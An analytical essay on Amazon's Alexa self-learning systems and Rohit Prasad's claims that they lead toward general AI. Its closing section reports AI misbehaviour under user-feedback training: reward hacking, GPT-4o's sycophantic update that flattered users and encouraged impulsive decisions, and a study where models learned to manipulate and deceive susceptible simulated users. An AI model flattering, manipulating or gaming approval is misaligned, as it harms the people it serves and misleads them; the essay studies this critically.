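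Results looked much better in a live test, where defects fell from 72.9 to 42.2 percent of the requests that the new system handled differently. That test covered only about 20 intents, and an automatic defect detector scored it. The same kind of detector had supplied the training labels, so any failures that it tends to miss would have gone undetected in both the training and the test.

### Retraining or rewriting?

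Prasad described MARUPA as a complement to the rewriting system. Amazon can add or delete one rewrite without affecting any other request, but an entry for "play babe shark" doesn't help with a phrase that isn't in the table.

A retrained model can apply what it has learned to wordings that no customer has used before, which is why Prasad thought the approach promising for unusual requests. It can also apply the error in a bad label to other requests. Park's team suspected that Alexa began sending some requests to the wrong kind of media because the word "play" so often refers to another kind. To fix such an error, engineers have to find the faulty examples and retrain the model, or add a rewrite on top, because there is no single line to delete.

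### Automating the annotator's job

By 2022 Amazon wanted to move Alexa's model development from mainly manual annotation to mainly self-learning, which Sarikaya described as a multiyear effort. Customer feedback is often just a yes or a no, while training requires transcripts, intents and slots. His team built a model that produces those labels from the conversation and the feedback.

They tested the model by comparing its labels and a single annotator's with labels that three annotators had agreed on. The model was slightly more accurate than the single annotator but had a slightly lower F1 score, which combines how many of its positive labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Sarikaya said that by keeping only the model's most confident labels, the team could significantly exceed human performance and still label far more data than people could. That would leave the uncertain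 cases unlabeled, and those are often the most useful for training.

The comparison with people covered only two tasks, grouping requests by goal and judging whether the customer achieved that goal. For intents and slots, Sarikaya compared the model with one that ignored context, and he gave no results for transcripts. His evidence therefore doesn't show that the system matched annotators at the labeling that Alexa's speech and language models mostly depend on.

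In June 2022, Aaron Eakin and Angela Sun of Alexa's speech team presented a system that updates speech recognition models in near real time. According to Amazon Science's *reMARS revisited*, it learns from live requests without storing them or retraining from scratch, so it can keep up with new names and topics. They said it had replaced human labeling "in certain models", but the published summary includes no error rates. Because the system discards the audio, annotators can't replay a recording to find out why a model learned something wrong.

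*A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues at Amazon, later combined many of these methods into a general design. In it, a "feedback interpreter" estimates from each conversation whether the customer was satisfied. Other components use these estimates to try rewrites, block harmful ones, identify which part of Alexa failed, and produce new training data for that part.

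All of this depends on the interpreter, which Amazon trained partly on manual annotations. To check it, annotators reviewed 20,000 exchanges. Rewriting had reduced defects by 19.8 percent according to the interpreter and 17.1 percent according to the annotators. The two estimates are close enough for the interpreter to be useful, but its estimate was higher in six of eight categories, so Amazon's automatic measurements may slightly overstate how much its systems improve.

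Over six weeks, the combined rewriting methods changed about 5.2 percent of requests and cut defects among them by about 18 percent. The system therefore fixed less than 1 percent of all requests, even if all the rewritten ones would otherwise have failed.

Liu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge human labor more openly than Prasad did in his slogans. They write that annotation "remains a critical step" in building the first version of a model, because a system can't learn from customers before it has any. High-quality speech recognition typically needs tens of thousands of hours of speech, and language understanding often needs hundreds of examples for each intent. Staff also approve or write some rewrites for rarely used apps, where customers provide too little feedback.

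### Teaching Alexa what "study mode" means

Nearly all the feedback these systems use is unintentional. Liu and Guo's team found that 93 percent of the feedback on failed exchanges was implicit. Customers volunteered another 2.5 percent, and the remaining 4.5 percent came from their answers to Alexa's questions. Interactive teaching, which Prasad announced in September 2020 and Amazon launched that December, relies on such questions.

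Amazon Science's *New Alexa features* follows a customer who says, "Alexa, set the living room light to study mode." Four functions, each using deep learning, handle what comes next:

1. **Understanding-gap detection** finds the part that Alexa can't interpret. Here the model recognizes a request to set a light but has low confidence in every reading of "study mode", so Alexa asks what it means. The model also has to ignore requests that the customer has abandoned, such as "set the lights to, umm, never mind".
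2. **Concept interpretation** extracts the definition from the answer. If the customer says, "I usually study at night by setting the light to 50% brightness," Alexa keeps only "50% brightness".
3. **Dialogue management** checks whether the answer is usable. "A good brightness level for reading" isn't, so Alexa asks a simpler question, such as what brightness or color the customer wants.
4. **Declarative reasoning** deals with statements that are really requests. If a customer says "it's dark in here" and teaches Alexa to turn on a light, this function checks that the action makes sense before Alexa stores it.

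Alexa saves the definition to the customer's account and can reuse it elsewhere, so asking for study mode in the office also sets the light there to 50 percent. It can also apply what it learned about a dark room to the phrase "I can't see anything here." Customers can tell Alexa to forget the latest definition or all of them. At launch, the feature worked only with smart-home devices.

In his 2021 article, Prasad wrote that Alexa was learning thousands of new smart-home concepts every day "without any manual labeling". That is a fair description of how Alexa learns each concept, since the customer supplies the definition. It doesn't cover the models that make this kind of teaching possible, which had to be trained on examples.

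The number is also hard to interpret. If a thousand households teach Alexa "study mode", that could count as one concept or a thousand. Neither Prasad's article nor Amazon's announcement gives the share of lessons that succeeded, how often Alexa stored the wrong definition, or how many customers used a definition again.

Even a perfect record would be weak evidence about annotation. Each definition applies to only one account and leaves the shared model unchanged, so these lessons mostly don't replace an annotator's work. No annotator could have worked out the right brightness from the request.

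The same applies to the preferences that Sarikaya described in 2022. A customer could say "Alexa, learn my preferences" and then say they support the Warriors or like Italian restaurants, and Alexa could use the answer for the next request. Alexa could also start this conversation itself after a customer repeated a request several times.

Some explicit feedback can improve the shared models. When Alexa asks "Did you mean play Staring at the Sun?" and the customer says no, the customer labels the suggested rewrite as wrong, much as an annotator would. The system keeps the rejected rewrite as a negative example that Amazon can use in retraining.

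## Prasad's argument from self-learning to general AI

Systems like these could save Amazon the cost of labels, and from 2021 Prasad also presented them as steps toward general AI, meaning a system that handles many kinds of tasks and learns new ones, as people do.

In his 2021 article for Amazon Science, Prasad offers "one definition of generalization": coping reliably with situations that are new to the system, and learning from them "with minimal human supervision". His example, in the next sentence, is the rewriting system. This is an odd choice because the system acts only after many customers have run into the same problem, when the situation is no longer new. It fits the part about minimal supervision much better.

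In December 2021 Prasad set out the argument more fully in another article for Amazon Science. What he called the "most pragmatic definition" of general intelligence consists of three abilities:

1. learning several tasks jointly, instead of modeling each one separately
2. continually adapting to changes within known tasks, without explicit human supervision
3. learning new tasks directly from interacting with users

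The article contains evidence for each ability. A large language model called the Alexa Teacher Model corresponds to the first, self-learning to the second, and the features that customers can teach to the third. Prasad explicitly connects only the Teacher Model to its ability, but the other two connections are easy to see.

### One model for many tasks

*Alexa Teacher Model* (FitzGerald, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) explains how Amazon built the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the researchers hid 15 percent of the words or word pieces in a huge collection of public text and trained the model to fill them in. Nobody had to label the text, because the original already contained the answers. The largest version had 9.3 billion parameters and learned from 12 languages. Since Alexa deals with speech, the team rewrote 70 percent of the text the way a speech recognizer would produce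 it, so that "7:30AM" became "seven thirty a. m."

The researchers then trained the model on the same exercise with about 50 million more examples. Roughly two-thirds were anonymized requests to Alexa, and the rest was public text, included to keep the model from forgetting ordinary language. The researchers also thinned out the most common requests by reducing each request's count to its square root, so a request that customers had made 100 times appeared 10 times.

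A model this large is too slow to answer customers, so the team used distillation, the teacher-student method that Amazon had already applied to speech. For the live tests, a 170-million-parameter model learned mainly from a 2.3-billion-parameter teacher, then served as the teacher for a 17-million-parameter student. Finally, the team fine-tuned the student on requests that people had labeled with intents and slots.

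The extra round of pretraining on Alexa requests reduced intent errors by 3.9 percent and slot errors by 7 percent, compared with pretraining on public text alone. In live A/B tests in two locales, the small student models reduced an automatic measure of customer dissatisfaction by 3.7 and 4.9 percent. For requests outside the 500 most common, the reductions were 10.3 and 7.5 percent. The models that the student models replaced were smaller and had been trained on Wikipedia in a single language, but FitzGerald's team found that the difference in size explained very little of the improvement.

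This is Prasad's best evidence of generality. Engineers could start from one model when they added a language or a feature, and he later said that Amazon was also using its knowledge for speech recognition and for understanding visual scenes. But the model meets his first condition only loosely, because it was trained on one task, filling in blanks, and engineers then fine-tuned copies of it for particular jobs.

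It also didn't get its generality from customer feedback. Customers' requests went into the training as text, with no indication of whether Alexa had answered them well. Amazon used their reactions only at the end, to measure dissatisfaction. A later model with 20 billion parameters, described in *AlexaTM 20B* (2022), was also trained without customer feedback. It learned to restore deleted stretches of text and, for a fifth of the training, to continue a document from its opening.

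The Teacher Model also did not remove the need for labels. Prasad claimed that it gave better results "from the same amount of task-specific training data", which is a gain in accuracy. FitzGerald and colleagues write that pretraining was less effective because Amazon's labeled datasets were already large. Three of the datasets they used for testing had 80,000 to 90,000 hand-labeled training requests each.

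### Adapting, and learning something new

The rewriting system satisfies the second condition, at least if "explicit" supervision excludes the labels used for the defect detector and annotators' weekly checks. When customers start getting a new song's name wrong, the system can find a correction within hours. But it gives Alexa no new abilities, because a rewrite can only send a request to a function Alexa already has. Customers' rephrasings could not have taught it to translate a conversation or recognize a face.

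Interactive teaching comes closer to the third condition, but the thousands of daily lessons that Prasad cited in 2021 were all about smart homes. "Study mode" is a new name for a brightness setting that Alexa could already produce. In June 2022 Prasad told Amazon Science that Alexa could also apply terms for lighting settings to speakers. This is a modest generalization, since a customer doesn't have to explain the same word again for another device.

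He gave a better example in the December 2021 article, a feature called Custom Sound Event Detection. A customer plays Alexa a few examples of a sound, such as a particular doorbell. A neural network represents each sound as a point in a mathematical space, with similar sounds close together, and Alexa treats a new sound that lands near the examples as the same doorbell. Alexa can then recognize a sound that it couldn't before. But the feature still needs a few labeled examples, and the customer acts as an unpaid annotator by providing them.

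A more serious weakness is that the three abilities belonged to different systems. The Teacher Model didn't learn from customers' reactions, and the rewriting table couldn't learn a new task. Prasad said in 2022 that Alexa "can't just be a collection of special-purpose AI modules", but his evidence for general intelligence was rather like such a collection. A more convincing result would have been one system that got better at one task because of what customers had taught it about another.

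### Ambient intelligence

These abilities would come together in what Prasad called ambient intelligence, AI that is spread through a person's surroundings, responds to requests, anticipates needs, and otherwise stays out of the way. It would draw on microphones, cameras, ultrasound and other sensors. Alexa already had a feature called Hunches, which might detect that a light was still on at night and offer to turn it off.

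It could also guess what a customer would want next. Someone who asks how long to steep tea may want a timer, so Alexa offers to set one. To find such pairs, Amazon used pointwise mutual information, which compares how likely a request is in one context with how likely it is in general:

PMI(tea, timer) = log [P(timer | tea) / P(timer)]

If timers make up 2 percent of all requests but 20 percent of those that follow a question about tea, the ratio is 10 and the score, its base-2 logarithm, is about 3.3. A score of zero would mean that timer requests are as common after a tea question as they are overall. Each suggestion connects two things that Alexa could already do. Amazon then tracked whether the suggestions helped and suppressed those that did badly, so this too was a form of learning from customers.

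Prasad often cited the share of smart-home interactions that Alexa initiated, which was one in four in December 2021 and over 30 percent by the following June. That share includes routines, which are sequences of actions that run on a trigger. In an interview with Amazon, he described his own routine, in which stopping his alarm turns on the bedside light, gives him the weather and starts the radio news. Alexa doesn't need to predict anything when the customer has specified the steps in advance.

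In 2022, Prasad reasoned that customers kept demanding more, that a set of specialized modules couldn't satisfy them, and that Alexa therefore had to learn on its own and apply what it learned in new contexts. He concluded, "That's why the ambient-intelligence path leads to generalizable intelligence". The conclusion doesn't follow. He had shown that Alexa needed to generalize to succeed, but not that its makers knew how to make it do so.

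Prasad was more careful in December 2021, when he acknowledged "multiple paths to general AI, each with years of fundamental research ahead" and called Alexa's path pragmatic because each advance would also make the product more useful. That is a sensible reason for Amazon to choose this path, but it concerns business and motivation and would hold even if another path reached general AI sooner.

Prasad could fairly reply that much of this criticism holds him to a standard he never adopted. He was offering partial steps under a practical definition, he called common sense "still elusive" for conversational AI, and he said people were still the best example of generalization. Constant use by millions of people also exposes a system to changes that a fixed dataset can't contain, such as new albums, new devices, and phrases whose meanings shift within a few months. Researchers can't find out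 whether a model keeps up with these changes by testing it on last year's recordings.

This is a good argument for learning after release, and it makes self-learning more interesting than its narrow results suggest. But exposure to change only gives a system material to learn from. Most requests to Alexa were short and involved a limited set of services, and a system can become extremely good at handling those without learning to do anything else.

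### From Alexa to AGI

Prasad's definition changed as his job grew. The table shows it in the December 2021 article, his June 2022 re:MARS talk, his interview on becoming head of the Alexa business, and a September 2023 interview with the news site Semafor.

| Occasion | Range of tasks | Adapting to change | Learning new things |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Learns several jointly | Within known tasks, without explicit human supervision | Directly from users |
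| June 2022 | Accomplishes several | Evolves rapidly with its environment | With minimal external human input |
| On becoming head of Alexa | Learns several | Continually, with limited human supervision | Not mentioned |
| September 2023 | Any task the user wants | Not mentioned | With minimal human input |

Prasad's definition changed in two ways. After 2021, it no longer included learning directly from users, the part closest to self-learning. It also came to cover a wider range of tasks. At re:MARS, as VentureBeat also reported, Prasad insisted that he did not mean an all-knowing AI that could accomplish any task. Fifteen months later, he told Albergotti (2023), in *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI "capable of any tasks that you want it to do".

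By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Amazon had put Prasad in charge of a new AGI organization. He presented this as continuity, saying "our arc has always been generalized intelligence". The technical account he gave Albergotti was mostly about how Amazon had built Alexa's new language model. The model had learned to predict text from public and in-house data. Amazon had then fine-tuned it for voice and connected it to devices, so that a customer who says "it's hot in here" gets an offer to adjust the thermostat rather than a suggestion to go to the beach. Prasad said years of work on Alexa had taught his team how to align such models, but he didn't mention corrections learned from rephrasings. He called large language models a "waypoint" toward general intelligence and said the way they learn was "still primitive".

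His team went on to build Amazon's Nova models. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, recalled press reports that the company's Alexa and AGI efforts had fallen behind competitors. In one of these, a June 2024 magazine article, more than a dozen people who had worked on Alexa's AI described a missed opportunity, which the magazine attributed partly to a lack of adequate data. This counts against the idea that a huge customer base is a special advantage. Billions of requests for music and timers may be the wrong material for a model that has to hold a long conversation. When Prasad's departure became public, Amazon was using Anthropic's Claude model to answer some queries in its new assistant, Alexa+.

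Prasad left Amazon at the end of 2025. The following July, the company confirmed job cuts in the AGI organization (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). In October 2026, Prasad became chief executive of Boston Dynamics, the robot maker owned by Hyundai. In a statement published in INDIA New England News' *Boston Dynamics Appoints Rohit Prasad as Chief Executive Officer* (2026), he promises intelligent systems that "create meaningful value in real-world environments". He showed a similar interest in AI that works among people and objects while at Alexa, but in the statement he doesn't mention learning from the people who use the robots.

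### When users train language models

When Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, it described a fairly simple kind of learning, in which customers could tell the assistant to remember recipes, important dates and dietary preferences. This resembles interactive teaching over a wider range of subjects, and it personalizes the assistant for one household. Amazon's privacy terms also allow it to use transcripts to improve its services, but this is much vaguer than Prasad's 2021 claims about automatic corrections.

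Other researchers have tested his broader idea on chatbots, whose users also rephrase, complain and press buttons. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would earn a "love" reaction. They then used its predictions, along with measures of helpfulness and safety, to train a chatbot, which received 28 percent more of these reactions in a live test. So feedback from ordinary users can change a language model's behavior in the intended direction without an annotator judging each reply. But the test measured success by the same kind of reaction the chatbot was trained to earn. The researchers also warned of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

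Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi got more mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They looked for implicit feedback in users' follow-up messages in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Training on what users had asked for in those messages improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The feedback's value also depended heavily on the quality of the user's first prompt. Alexa's rewriting system mostly avoided this problem because a second attempt at naming a song usually makes clear what the first one meant, while a complaint about an essay may show only that the user is unhappy.

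The best-known failure was OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests had looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

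A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training rewards each answer with

R = q + λa

where q is the answer's quality, a is the user's approval, and λ is the weight on approval. An honest answer to someone with a bad business plan scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval. A flattering one scores 6 and 9. When λ is 0.25, the honest answer wins by 9.25 to 8.25. The two are level at 0.5, and when λ is 1 the flattering answer wins by 15 to 13. The users haven't changed and neither have the answers, and every increase in λ could look like a decision to listen to customers more.

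Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to target them while behaving acceptably with the rest. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real products, but a company that watches only the overall satisfaction rate could easily miss it.

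Alexa was less exposed to this danger in 2021 because most of its customers could judge the result. Somebody who asks for Imagine Dragons knows whether Imagine Dragons is playing. With medical or financial advice, customers often can't tell a good answer from a pleasant one, so their approval is a much poorer guide to quality. A mild early case of the same problem occurred when the rewriting system counted the customers who settled for a chart hit as satisfied.

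Prasad wanted Alexa to move in the riskier direction and become an adviser and companion. He told the re:MARS audience that "empathy and affect are key for building trust". He also said that Alexa should be trustworthy, meaning discreet, fair and ethical, and in 2023 he talked about aligning language models so that they don't make things up. But in these articles and interviews he did not discuss whether an assistant trained to satisfy its customers might learn to please them in ways that harm them.
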